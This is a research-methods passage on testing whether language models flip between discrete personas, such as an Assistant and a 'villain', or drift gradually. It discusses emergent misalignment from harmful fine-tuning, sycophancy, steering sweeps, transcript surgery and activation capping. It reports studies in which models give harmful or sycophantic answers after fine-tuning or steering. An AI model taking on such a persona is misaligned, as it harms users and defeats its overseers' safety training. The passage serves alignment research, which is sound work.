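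Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil persona. Before harmful training, they measured how far the activations for 822 test prompts were from the average activation for the training prompts. After training, prompts closer to the training data drew more evil answers. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The relationship disappeared when they instead used a system prompt to make a model act evil. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that activations from before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterward.

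This shows that the harm is uneven in a partly predictable way. It doesn't show that the answer to any one prompt changes gradually, because Li and colleagues averaged scores within bins of up to 20 prompts. The averages would also decline smoothly if each prompt flipped abruptly at a different distance.

The format of the training data also affected the rate of misalignment, even when the content was the same. When bad medical advice was rewritten as code and insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice made it more misaligned.

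There is also evidence that different kinds of harmful training data change models in similar ways. The toxic persona feature was active in every misaligned model that Wang and colleagues examined, including those trained on code. According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but general misalignment is more stable and more efficient. In *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* (2025), the weight changes from different harmful tasks pointed in similar directions, and models with weights partway between those of two harmful models were still harmful.

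These findings are compatible with Li and colleagues' if harmful datasets share some directions but not others, and share the most when their formats are similar. A shared direction doesn't imply a switch, because a model can move along it by any amount. Testing models with weights at many points between the original and a harmful version would show whether behavior changes gradually.

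## Testing for separate states in individual runs

To test whether a model has separate personas, a researcher can run the same prompt many times and examine each result individually. The model, prompt, temperature and steering strength stay fixed, so the runs differ only in the randomly sampled tokens. Pooling results from different prompts can't replace this test, because Dubiński and colleagues found that the same harmful training can affect answers to different questions in different ways.

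The activation is the same in every run before the model has written anything, so the researcher has to measure the projection later, such as at the hundredth token of the reply.

### How widely the runs spread

Suppose the Assistant's runs have an average projection of 10 and the villain's an average of 6, and that runs within each persona vary with a standard deviation of 1. At some steering strength, the mean over all runs is 8. If half the runs are in each persona, the variance (the squared standard deviation) is

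variance = variance within a persona + π(1 − π)Δ² = 1 + 0.25 × 16 = 5

where π is the villain's share and Δ is the distance between the two averages. If every run is instead a blend centered on 8 with the same standard deviation of 1, the variance is 1. Twenty runs are usually enough to tell these apart, since a sample of 20 blended runs would rarely have a variance above 2.

The comparison works only if the researcher knows how much a single persona varies, because a blend with a standard deviation of 2.2 would also have a variance of about 5. The researcher can estimate this variation from unsteered runs for the Assistant and from strongly steered runs for the villain. Tracking the variance as steering increases also helps. In the mixture, the variance rises from 1 to 5 as the villain's share goes from 0 to 50%, then falls back to 1 as the share reaches 100%. In a blend, it stays at 1 if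 all the runs move together, but it could also rise at intermediate steering strengths if some runs move earlier than others.

Rare personas barely affect the variance. If the villain appears in 1% of runs, the variance is 1.16, and a researcher who collects 100 runs has a 37% chance of never seeing the villain.

### One peak or two

A histogram of the projections contains more information than the variance. In the example, the mixture has one peak near 10 and another near 6, while the blend has a single peak at 8. With few runs, though, a histogram can show several peaks by chance.

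Hartigan's dip test is a standard way to check whether runs fall into separate states. The "dip" is the largest gap between the data's cumulative distribution, which gives the share of runs at or below each value, and that of the best-fitting distribution with one peak (*Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, 2025). It is close to 0 for a large single-peaked sample and reaches 0.25 if half the runs share one value and the other half share another. To test whether a dip is larger than expected by chance, software draws many samples of the same size from a flat distribution, which only just counts as single-peaked. The usual rule, described in *Quantifying Polarization* (2025), is to infer more than one peak if the data's dip is at or above the 95th percentile of the dips in those samples.

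A single peak doesn't rule out two personas. Two equally common groups with normal (bell-shaped) distributions and equal standard deviations merge into one peak if their averages are no more than two standard deviations apart. If the Assistant averaged 10 and the villain 8.2 in the example, the histogram would have one peak, even though every run belonged to one persona or the other. The averages have to be further apart for a rarer persona to form its own peak, by more than about 3.3 standard deviations if its share is 10%. Averaging the projection over more tokens can reduce the variation within each group and reveal a second peak, if each reply stays in one persona.

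Mixture fitting can sometimes detect groups that have merged into one peak. The researcher fits one normal curve to the projections, then a weighted sum of two, and compares the fits. The second model has five adjustable numbers instead of two, so it always fits at least as well. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this:

BIC = k·log(n) − 2·log(L)

where k is the number of adjustable numbers, n is the number of runs, and L is the probability density that the fitted model assigns to the data. A lower BIC is better. With 100 runs, the three extra numbers cost 13.8, so two curves win only if they make the data about 1,000 times as probable as one curve does.

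But this test assumes that each group is normal, and two curves can fit better than one just because a single group is lopsided. *OSPD* (2026), a paper on training models to stay in character, measured how uncertain a model was about each next token. Two normal curves fit better than one by 842 points of BIC in role-playing dialogue, 127 in math problems and 53 in ordinary chat. The paper interprets the role-playing result as evidence of two kinds of position in the text, those where the character's profile strongly guides the next word and those where it hardly matters. This is plausible, but uncertainty can't fall below zero, so its distribution is often lopsided, and with enough tokens two normal curves will fit almost any lopsided distribution better than one. A fairer test would compare the two normal curves with a single skewed one, or use the dip test, which allows a single peak of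 any shape.

### Two peaks in behavior from one group of runs

A histogram of the model's answer probabilities can have two peaks even when all the runs belong to one group. Suppose the log-odds of the villain's answer are normally distributed across runs with a mean of zero. The logistic function compresses both tails, so all log-odds above 2.2 become probabilities between 90% and 100%. If the variance of the log-odds exceeds 2, the histogram of probabilities has two peaks.

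| Probability of the villain's answer | Share of runs, log-odds variance 1 | Share of runs, log-odds variance 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 8% | 32% |
| 20–40% | 26% | 12% |
| 40–60% | 31% | 11% |
| 60–80% | 26% | 12% |
| 80–100% | 8% | 32% |

In the right-hand column, most runs strongly favor one answer or the other, yet the log-odds have a single peak at zero. If each unit of projection adds 2 to the log-odds, as in the running steering example, projections with a standard deviation of 1.5 are enough to produce this column.

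The same effect could contribute to the extreme ratings that Costa and Vicente found when they repeated the experiment with a personality questionnaire. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 60% of GPT-4o's answers were at an endpoint of the scale, compared with 30% before fine-tuning and 27% after fine-tuning on secure code.

Groups can also be clear in the activations but hard to see in the text. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, gave Gemma 2 prompts for three sycophantic characters: one that agrees out of warmth, one that flatters to win approval, and one that avoids conflict. A clustering method perfectly separated the activations for these characters and a neutral baseline. A judge model that read only the responses identified the right condition 57.8% of the time.

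The prompts created those groups, so the result doesn't show that the model would fall into them on its own. Jain and colleagues also used situations that put different kinds of social pressure on the model without assigning it a character. A linear classifier distinguished the three kinds of sycophancy 96.7% of the time. But a classifier can succeed even when there is no gap between the groups. For example, it could learn to separate heights below 170 cm from heights above 170 cm, although height varies continuously.

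A researcher has to look at both projections and outputs. If the projections have one peak and the behavior has two, a steep readout is the simplest explanation, although the chosen direction might also miss the relevant difference. Two peaks in both are better evidence for separate personas, especially if the runs fall into the same two groups on both measures.

### Harmful answers that occur together

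A persona should affect many answers at once, so another test is to ask several questions in each run and count the harmful answers. Suppose 20% of all answers are harmful and each run contains ten questions. If 20% of the runs give only harmful answers and the rest give none, every count is either 10 or 0, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being harmful, the mean is still 2, but the variance is 10 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Variance above the independent value is called overdispersion. If the harmful rate p differs between questions but still averages 20%, the independent value is the sum of p(1 − p) over the questions, which is lower than 1.6.

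The questions in a run have to share a transcript. If a researcher asks each one in a new conversation, nothing links the answers, and the counts will look independent whatever personas the model has.

But answers in one conversation also influence each other. Suppose the first answer has a 1 in 5 chance of being harmful, and that after n answers, h of them harmful, the chance for the next is (1 + h)/(5 + n). One harmful answer then raises the chance from 20% to 33%. Over ten questions, the number of harmful answers has a variance of 4 across runs, although every run starts out the same. The probability of each sequence of answers would be unchanged if the answers didn't affect each other and each run instead had its own fixed rate of harmful answers, drawn from a particular continuous distribution. No analysis of the answers alone can separate these two cases, but rewriting earlier answers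 and checking whether later ones change could. A simpler precaution is to let each run produce some text, copy the transcript, and ask each question in its own copy, so that the answers share a history but can't influence one another. Ding and colleagues did this with coding sessions.

Differences between conversations can also cause overdispersion. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) examined how faithfully a voice assistant delivered care sessions to older adults, and labeled 455 of the assistant's 4,338 turns as drift. If drift affected turns independently at that rate, about two-thirds of the 449 sessions would contain drift, but only 36% did, so drift was concentrated in certain sessions. However, the odds of drift were roughly 3 to 36 times as high in physical wellness sessions as in other types, and in most types drift was more common in the later middle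 of a session. These differences explain at least part of the concentration without a drifting state that switches on and off.

### Separate classes or a continuous factor

Even if harmful answers cluster because runs differ, the difference between runs may be continuous. Suppose half the runs have a 40% chance of a harmful answer on every question and the other half have no chance. Over ten questions, the number of harmful answers per run has a mean of 2 and a variance of 5.2. A continuous range of rates, most of them low and a few high, can give the same mean and variance. With one such range (a beta distribution with parameters 0.6 and 2.4), 36% of runs have no harmful answers and 3% have eight or more, compared with 50% and 0.6% in the two-state case. Telling these two cases apart takes about a hundred runs, and a differently shaped continuous range might match the two-state counts more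 closely.

Correlations between questions don't help to decide. With two classes of run, the covariance between the scores on questions i and j is

π(1 − π)dᵢdⱼ

where dᵢ is the difference between the two classes' average scores on question i. If one continuous factor affects all the questions instead, the covariance is λᵢλⱼ, where λᵢ is the strength of the factor's effect on question i. Setting λᵢ = dᵢ√(π(1 − π)) makes the two formulas equal for every pair of questions. For example, if 20% of runs are misaligned and score 50 points lower on every question, each covariance is 0.16 × 2,500 = 400. A continuous factor that lowers every score by 20 points per standard deviation gives 400 as well.

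The psychologists Peter Molenaar and Alexander von Eye showed in 1994 that this holds more generally. A model with several classes matches the covariances of a model with continuous factors when there is one fewer factor than there are classes. Methods that use only covariances, such as principal component analysis, therefore can't show whether personas are separate. The researcher has to look at the shape of the distribution, for example by averaging each run's scores and checking whether the averages form two groups.

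### Fitting steps and ramps to each run

The order of events within a run provides different evidence. A run that switches persona should have one jump in its projections, while a drifting run should have a slope. A researcher can fit a step and a ramp to each run and compare the fits. Both shapes have a starting level and a final level, but the step has a single switching point, while the ramp has separate points where the slope begins and ends. A step is a ramp of zero width, so the ramp always fits at least as well, and the comparison needs to penalize its extra parameter.

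This works for a single run only if the change is large enough relative to the noise. Suppose a conversation has 12 replies, and the projection varies from reply to reply with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the projection drops from 10 to 2 after the sixth reply, the data will typically be about 30,000 times as probable under the true step as under the best straight line. If it drops only from 10 to 7, the factor is about four, which is too small to tell a step from a straight line with confidence. A ramp that lasted only two or three replies would be even harder to tell from a step.

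Neuroscientists have argued over this comparison since 2015. In their experiments, macaque monkeys watch a cloud of moving dots and report its direction by looking toward a target. In the lateral intraparietal area, a brain region, the average firing rate of many neurons ramps up or down while the monkey decides. Averaging sudden jumps that happen at different times would produce the same ramp, though researchers had commonly interpreted it as the gradual accumulation of evidence.

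Latimer, Yates and colleagues (2015), in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, fitted two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In the ramp model, the firing rate wandered randomly with a steady drift until it reached an upper limit. In the step model, it jumped once from a neutral level to a high or a low one. The step model described 31 of the 40 neurons better.

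Latimer and colleagues also lined up the trials at the inferred moment of the step, and the average firing rate jumped sharply there. They acknowledged that such plots can't rule out ramps by themselves. Lining up noisy runs at their largest jump produces a step in the average even when every run drifts, as in Harris's simulated rats.

Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) argued in *Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps"* that the ramp model was too restrictive to be a fair competitor, because the ramp had to start at a fixed time while the step could occur at any time. The monkey probably used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of each trial, which lasted 500 to 1,000 milliseconds, so a short ramp that began at varying times would have looked more like a step. They also cited experiments in which monkeys saw a sequence of shapes, each providing some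 evidence. The neurons' firing changed by a graded amount with each shape, and later shapes had as much effect as earlier ones. If each neuron jumped only once, later shapes should have less effect, because more of the neurons would already have jumped.

Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another restriction in the ramp model. Its firing rate could level off at a high value, but a falling rate kept falling until it was near zero. Real neurons often settle at around 10 spikes per second, and every late spike counted against the ramp. The comparison correctly identified nearly all simulated neurons that followed the ramp model, but it strongly favored steps when the researchers added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same simulated rates. The real neurons showed a similar pattern. The ramp fitted better for five of the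 nine neurons whose low level was below 2 spikes per second, but for only four of the other 31.

Latimer and colleagues maintained in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* (2016) that steps gave a better statistical description of most neurons than the standard ramp model. This was true of the models they compared, but Zoltowski and colleagues later tested a ramp model that could settle above zero and let the firing rate respond nonlinearly. In *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons* (2019), they found that it accounted for about as many neurons as the step model. For many neurons, though, the fitted ramps had so much random movement that they were hard to distinguish from jumps.

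A comparison of persona trajectories could easily repeat these mistakes. If the ramp model made every conversation drift from the first turn, or kept the projection from ever settling in the villain's range, the comparison would favor steps for reasons unrelated to personas. Researchers can test their method on simulated conversations with ramps and with steps, but Zylberberg and Shadlen's result shows that the simulations must include the features of real data that could bias the method.

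### Beyond a choice between two models

Later studies often avoid choosing between two fixed shapes. *Single-trial latent neural population dynamics in frontal eye field during decisions* fitted hidden Markov models, in which a signal moves between states, and estimated the number of states from the data. The models that fitted best had many states with smooth transitions between them, which is closer to drift than to a jump. *Learning non-stationary Langevin dynamics from stochastic observations of latent trajectories* estimates a landscape on which the signal moves like a ball pushed around at random. The same model can produce ramps, when the landscape slopes steadily, or steps, when the ball must cross a ridge.

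Other checks use evidence outside the fit. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, a ramp fitted best on about half the trials and a step on the other half. The researchers then used other evidence, including when the signal crossed different thresholds, since a ramp crosses a low threshold before a high one while a step crosses both together. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (2025) used neural activity to estimate when an animal committed to a choice on each trial, then confirmed that sensory evidence affected the choice before that moment but not afterward. Similarly, a persona switch inferred from projections could be checked against a judge's labels of the text that were not used in the fit.

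*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, by Steinemann, Stine and colleagues, offers the closest parallel to a persona projection. They recorded up to 203 neurons at once and projected their combined activity onto a single direction. The variance across trials grew over time, and the correlations between earlier and later moments closely matched those of a random walk. Steps could produce the same variance and correlations if each trial jumped once, up or down with equal probability, and the jump times were spread evenly over the interval. The individual traces are stronger evidence for gradual change, since they meandered and slowly spread apart. But a projection adds up many components, so it could look smooth even if each component jumped at a different time. Latimer and colleagues raised this possibility for groups of neurons, and it applies equally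 to the thousands of numbers in an activation.

### Topics that look like personas

All these tests can mistake a change of topic for a change of persona. *White-Box Monitoring for Personality Mirroring in Conversational AI* projected Gemma 2 27B's activations onto directions associated with personality traits. When the simulated users had no assigned personality, the category of topic explained 53% to 64% of the variation. Suppose half of a set of conversations were about programming, with an average projection of 10, and half about poetry, with an average of 6. The projections would have two peaks and a variance of 5, like the two personas in the first example. A conversation that moved from programming to poetry would also show a step.

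Starting every run with the same prompt removes this problem at first, but the conversations can later move to different topics. One remedy is to subtract the activation of a neutral run on the same topic. In Jain and colleagues' data, activations for two characters in the same situation had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, nearly the same as for one character in two different situations. The characters separated clearly once the researchers subtracted the neutral activation for each situation. This subtraction is straightforward with prepared prompts, but a free conversation has no obvious neutral counterpart.

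Another option is to end every run with the same ordinary question and measure only the reply to it. The earlier topic remains in the transcript, so it can still affect that reply. Adjusting statistically for topic has a different weakness, because a persona can influence what the model writes about. If the villain keeps bringing up poisons, the adjustment would remove much of the difference between the villain and the Assistant.

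## Testing by changing activations and transcripts

Some explanations of persona change fit the same recorded runs equally well. For example, harmful answers may cluster in a conversation because each one makes the next more likely, or because that run had a high rate of harmful answers from the start. Researchers can often distinguish between such explanations by changing the model's activations or its transcript and observing what follows.

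### Scoring every sample in a steering sweep

A steering sweep runs the same prompts at many steering strengths. To tell drift from flips, a researcher needs small steps in strength, several samples per prompt at each strength, and a graded score for every sample. If all the scores fall together from 90 to 70 to 50, the replies are changing in degree. If the scores stay near 90 or 10 but more are near 10 at each step, only the share of each kind of reply is changing.

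Lu and colleagues steered models along the Assistant Axis at a range of strengths, using 50 roles that lie close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher. They paired each role with four system prompts and five questions such as "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations. At each strength, they reported how often the model replied as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman or a mystical character. As they steered further from the Assistant, Llama took on other characters more often than Qwen or Gemma did, split evenly between humans and nonhumans. Qwen tended to become human and Gemma nonhuman. Under extreme steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to mystical, theatrical prose.

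Shares alone can't show how the replies to each prompt changed. If the human share rose from 20% to 40%, 200 combinations might have switched outright to a human character, or every combination might have become twice as likely to produce one. The labels also hide differences of degree, since a name alone can decide them. A growing mystical share is consistent with replies that passed through a human character first and with replies that went straight from the Assistant to the mystic, so a researcher has to follow each prompt from one strength to the next to tell which happened.

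Jalal-Kamali tracked individual prompts in a related experiment on clarifying questions. He removed the direction for this behavior from Llama's activations at every layer, rather than adding it. In one half of the data, Llama asked a clarifying question on 21 of 50 prompts before the removal and on 9 after it. This net drop of 12 came from 16 changed replies, of which 14 lost their clarifying question and 2 gained one. When he removed a random direction instead, Llama asked a clarifying question on 19 prompts.

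For each prompt, *Genesis Steering* (2026) looks for the lowest dose that flips the response without ruining the text. The spread of these doses indicates how much of a smooth average curve comes from differences between prompts, but not how steeply the response to any one prompt changes. Measuring that steepness requires repeated samples just below and just above the prompt's flipping dose. For one-word answers, researchers can instead use the token probabilities to plot the log-odds, which distinguishes a steep logistic readout from a plateau.

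If there are plateaus, the steering strength needed to flip a behavior should depend on where each activation starts. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) mapped regions of activation space that correspond to different languages, then chose a separate steering strength for each activation to land it inside a region. If personas have similar regions, plotting each response against its activation's distance from the boundary should line up the jumps that averaging over prompts smooths out.

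### Raising and lowering the pressure

An up-and-down sweep tests for hysteresis. The researcher starts a conversation without steering, raises the strength a little before each reply until the persona changes, and then lowers it by the same steps. In the earlier feedback example, the model switches to the villain persona at m = 1.71 on the way up and switches back at m = 1.29 on the way down, a gap of 0.42.

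The loop area measures the total difference between the two paths. It equals the level on the way down minus the level on the way up, summed over all strengths and multiplied by the step size. In the earlier table, the levels differed by 0.85 at both m = 1.4 and m = 1.6, and were equal in the other rows. With steps of 0.2, the area is (0.85 + 0.85) × 0.2 = 0.34. If the model has a single response to each strength, the area is zero apart from noise.

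*Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* computed a similar area for an agent with an explicit emotional state. Software outside the language model stored a number for how positive the agent's mood was and wrote it into the prompt. In a scripted conversation of 25 turns, the user became hostile at turn 6 and conciliatory at turn 14. The formula was

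H = Σ (v↑(t) − v↓(t))·Δt

where v↓ is the mood up to its lowest point and v↑ is the mood afterward, rescaled to cover the same stretch of time. The area was 0 without a stored mood, 4.36 with a stored mood but no inertia, 6.85 with moderate inertia and 21.19 with high inertia.

The researcher built this hysteresis into the agent. On each turn, the stored mood changed by μ times its previous change, plus (1 − μ) times the difference between the mood of the latest text and the stored mood. If the mood of the text stays constant, the stored mood always settles at the same value, so there is only one resting state. With μ = 0.95, the high-inertia setting, the stored mood swings around that value, and the swings take about 27 turns to halve, longer than the whole conversation. The formula also compares moments in time instead of equal amounts of pressure. A test for hysteresis between personas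 should compare replies at the same steering strength.

Changing the speed of the sweep helps to distinguish a lag from two stable states. If the researcher collects two replies at each strength instead of one, a gap caused by a lag should shrink by about half. In the feedback example, the gap should shrink only toward 0.42. But very slow sweeps can mislead, because each extra reply adds a chance that an unusual reply will push the conversation into the other state early. These early switches narrow the gap even when there are two stable states, so the test needs several speeds and many conversations.

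The control repeats the sweep in the same order but starts a fresh conversation at every strength. Without earlier replies to sustain a persona, the model should switch at the same strength in both halves of the sweep. In the feedback example, every fresh conversation starts near the Assistant, so the switch would come at m = 1.71 both times. A gap between the two switching strengths would suggest another cause, such as a change in the judge model. Adding neutral exchanges can make the fresh conversations as long as the continuing ones.

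Steering is a better source of pressure here than user messages. In Shnaidman's sycophancy experiments, the simulated user moved from weak suggestion to strong insistence. If the user then became less insistent one message at a time, the strong claims would remain in the transcript, so the model would read different text at the same nominal pressure than it had on the way up. Steering leaves only the model's own words in the transcript, provided the software recomputes the stored vectors for earlier tokens.

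Simhi and colleagues found that mixing unrelated topics weakened the carryover they measured, so a sweep that jumps between topics could miss hysteresis that would appear in a conversation about one subject.

### Replacing the model's earlier replies

Transcript surgery starts with a conversation in which the persona has already flipped. The researcher keeps the user's messages, replaces the model's earlier replies with neutral text, and regenerates the next reply. If the Assistant persona returns, the earlier replies were sustaining the new one. If it doesn't, the user's messages, or any steering still in place, are enough to produce the new persona. Because an unmodified model has no memory beyond its transcript, the test can also show which part of the text sustains the persona.

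In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited conversations about tasks such as coding and arithmetic. They replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. Across five models, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1, but individual results changed much more: on tasks scored as pass or fail, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures.

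They also replaced one reply at a time and let the model rewrite everything after it, using 237 conversations in which the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. In 64% of these, replacing at least one reply improved the result, and in two-thirds of that group more than one reply had this effect. The same method could locate a persona flip. If a single sentence caused the switch to the villain, replacing the reply that contained it should bring back the Assistant, but if many weakly villainous replies had built up, replacing any one of them probably wouldn't.

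Some conversations selected because they flipped did so by chance, and would not flip again even if the transcript stayed the same. Li and colleagues therefore compared edited conversations with unedited ones that the model also continued afresh. In 40 conversations with Qwen3-14B, editing a single reply raised the score by 0.085 more than rerunning the conversation unedited. This control is necessary even at a temperature of 0, because when the researchers repeated 60 of their most influential edits, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

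Choosing replacement text is difficult. Replacing replies with "Acknowledged" lowered coding scores by 0.133, perhaps because the model could no longer see code it needed to revise. Repeating the word to match the original replies' length gave nearly the same result, so length did not explain the overall effect. Substituting ordinary Assistant replies would bias a persona test more, because they would serve as examples of the Assistant. Ding and colleagues restored the usual style with one short exchange of that kind.

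Another option is to delete the model's earlier replies. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) did this in conversations about videos, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 12.1 percentage points across six models. Deletion also moves the remaining text to earlier positions, so the researchers ran a version that kept the positions the same but prevented the model from reading its replies. They also found that wrong earlier replies biased later answers. The equivalent test for personas would insert villainous replies into a conversation in which the model never flipped. If the model then continued as the villain, the replies alone would be enough to sustain the persona.

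Shnaidman's transcripts contained both the user's false claims and the model's own answers to them, and Shnaidman notes that the experiments can't separate their effects. Replacing only the model's answers in the transcripts could separate them. The system prompt should stay the same, because it can also specify a persona. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studies agents whose persona remains in the conversation but is no longer in the system prompt.

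The main weakness of replacing the model's replies in a transcript is that the user's messages still respond to the original ones. For example, "I'm so glad you feel the same way" makes little sense after "Acknowledged", and it still suggests that the model had expressed affection. If a persona persists after the replacement, clues like this may be the reason.

### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues developed a way to keep a model near the Assistant without steering it all the time. Activation capping sets a lowest allowed projection, τ, and changes an activation only if it falls below that value:

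h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h,v⟩ is the projection h · v. If it is above τ, the minimum is 0 and the activation stays as it is. Otherwise the formula adds enough of v to bring the projection up to τ. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the activation (3, 1) projects to 2.6. A limit of τ = 4.6 would raise that to 4.6, as steering with m = 2 did, but it would leave a projection of 5 unchanged, whereas steering would raise it to 7. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls a lower limit like this a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.

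Capping had to cover several layers together to have a useful effect. It worked best on layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections from their default and role-playing responses. They tested the method on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with harmful requests. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues chose the settings using these same tests, so the results may slightly overstate the method's benefits.

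This is good evidence that the direction matters causally. If a low projection merely accompanied harmful behavior, raising it should not have prevented so much of the harm. But the result fits both drift and switching. Suppose τ is 8. The projection stops at 8 whether it would otherwise have fallen from 10 to 2 over ten turns or in a single turn. Lu and colleagues also replayed their example conversations with the same user messages, applying capping throughout. This eliminated the harmful replies, but also the change in persona that a researcher would need to observe.

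In one of those conversations, Qwen with capping was still willing to play the broker of insider information, but it refused the unethical requests or suggested legitimate alternatives. This is evidence against a simple switch between the villain and the default Assistant, because the model could keep the role without the harmful behavior.

Two changes to the experiment would reveal more about flips. Lu and colleagues tried only four values of τ, and raising it in small steps would show whether harm declines steadily or stops suddenly. A researcher could also start capping after a flip and remove the cap several replies later. If the villain returned immediately, the original pressure would still be producing it. If the Assistant remained, the replies written under the cap might be sustaining it.

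### Steering outside the normal range

Altered activations may be unlike any that the model normally computes. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt could produce exactly. But the proof doesn't address how close a steered activation is to a natural one, and the two could still be very close, so the result matters less than it may seem to. The practical danger comes from strong steering.

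In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), all 313 responses were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and 4 at strength 5. Very few responses were both coherent and harmful at strength 1, because the model still behaved normally, or at strength 5, because almost none were coherent. A researcher who plotted only this combined measure could mistake the breakdown at high strengths for a return to the Assistant.

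A loss of coherence can also look like a flip into a new persona. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B lost coherence sooner, and more steeply, when steering amplified a trait than when it suppressed one. A sudden change as steering toward a villain persona gets stronger may therefore have little to do with that persona. Reporting the share of incoherent text at every strength reveals such cases. Wang and colleagues used the highest strength at which no more than 10% of responses were incoherent, and *Genesis Steering* marks doses at which more than 10% of responses degenerate.

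Fluent text doesn't guarantee that the model is otherwise working normally. In Jalal-Kamali's sweep, Llama stayed fluent and on task under a push of 12, about equal to the typical length of its activations at that layer. But Jones reports that in Qwen2.5-7B, the largest push that kept multiplication accuracy within 5 points of normal was only 1% of the activation's length. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the models and directions differed. Still, a sweep should include a task with checkable answers.

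Models also differ in how large a push they tolerate relative to the activation's length. When Liu steered along the directions that single neurons write to, output collapsed when the push reached 1.4 to 1.7 times that length in the Qwen and Llama families, but at about 0.31 times in Gemma.

The effect of steering also depends on the path it takes through activation space. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the region of normal activations is curved, so pushing activations in a straight line tends to move them out of it, and stronger pushes move them further out. Steering along a curved path instead raised the probability of power-seeking answers in Llama-3.2-1B by 47 percentage points, compared with 16 for straight steering. But straight steering had a larger effect on rudeness, raising the same model's score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for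 curved steering.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared steering along straight and curved paths on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The curved path produced outputs closer to the unaltered model's. A persona that flips on a straight path might therefore change gradually on a curved one. Repeating a sweep along both paths, or replacing the steering with a graded series of prompts, would show whether the flip depends on leaving the region of normal activations.

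### Predictions for each case

The predictions below assume that the text stays coherent, that steering continues while the researcher replaces the replies, and that the researcher raises the lower limit τ in small steps. The cases can overlap. For example, a model can have a steep readout and also produce a mixture, because a steep readout describes how probabilities respond to steering, while a mixture or a blend describes the replies at a single strength.

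| Case | Fine sweep, every sample scored | Up-and-down sweep | Earlier replies replaced | Lower limit τ raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep readout | Log-odds of the villain's answer rise in a straight line | Same switching point both ways | Little change | Log-odds of harm fall steadily |
| Plateau | Log-odds barely move, then jump, at a strength that varies by prompt | Same switching point both ways | Little change, unless the new text moves the activation across a boundary | Little effect, then a sudden fall in harm |
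| Bistable switch | Fresh conversations flip at one strength, while continuing ones tend to keep their persona | Switches at a higher strength on the way up, even in fairly slow sweeps | Assistant returns if both states are stable at that strength | Conversations stop switching once τ is high enough |
| Mixture | Scores form two groups, and only the groups' sizes change | Same shares both ways if each reply is a new draw, but a gap if early replies commit the run | Both personas appear in the proportions found in fresh runs | Fewer villainous replies, but each is as villainous as before |
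| Blend | All scores move together through intermediate values | Same gradual path both ways | Little change | Every reply becomes somewhat less villainous |
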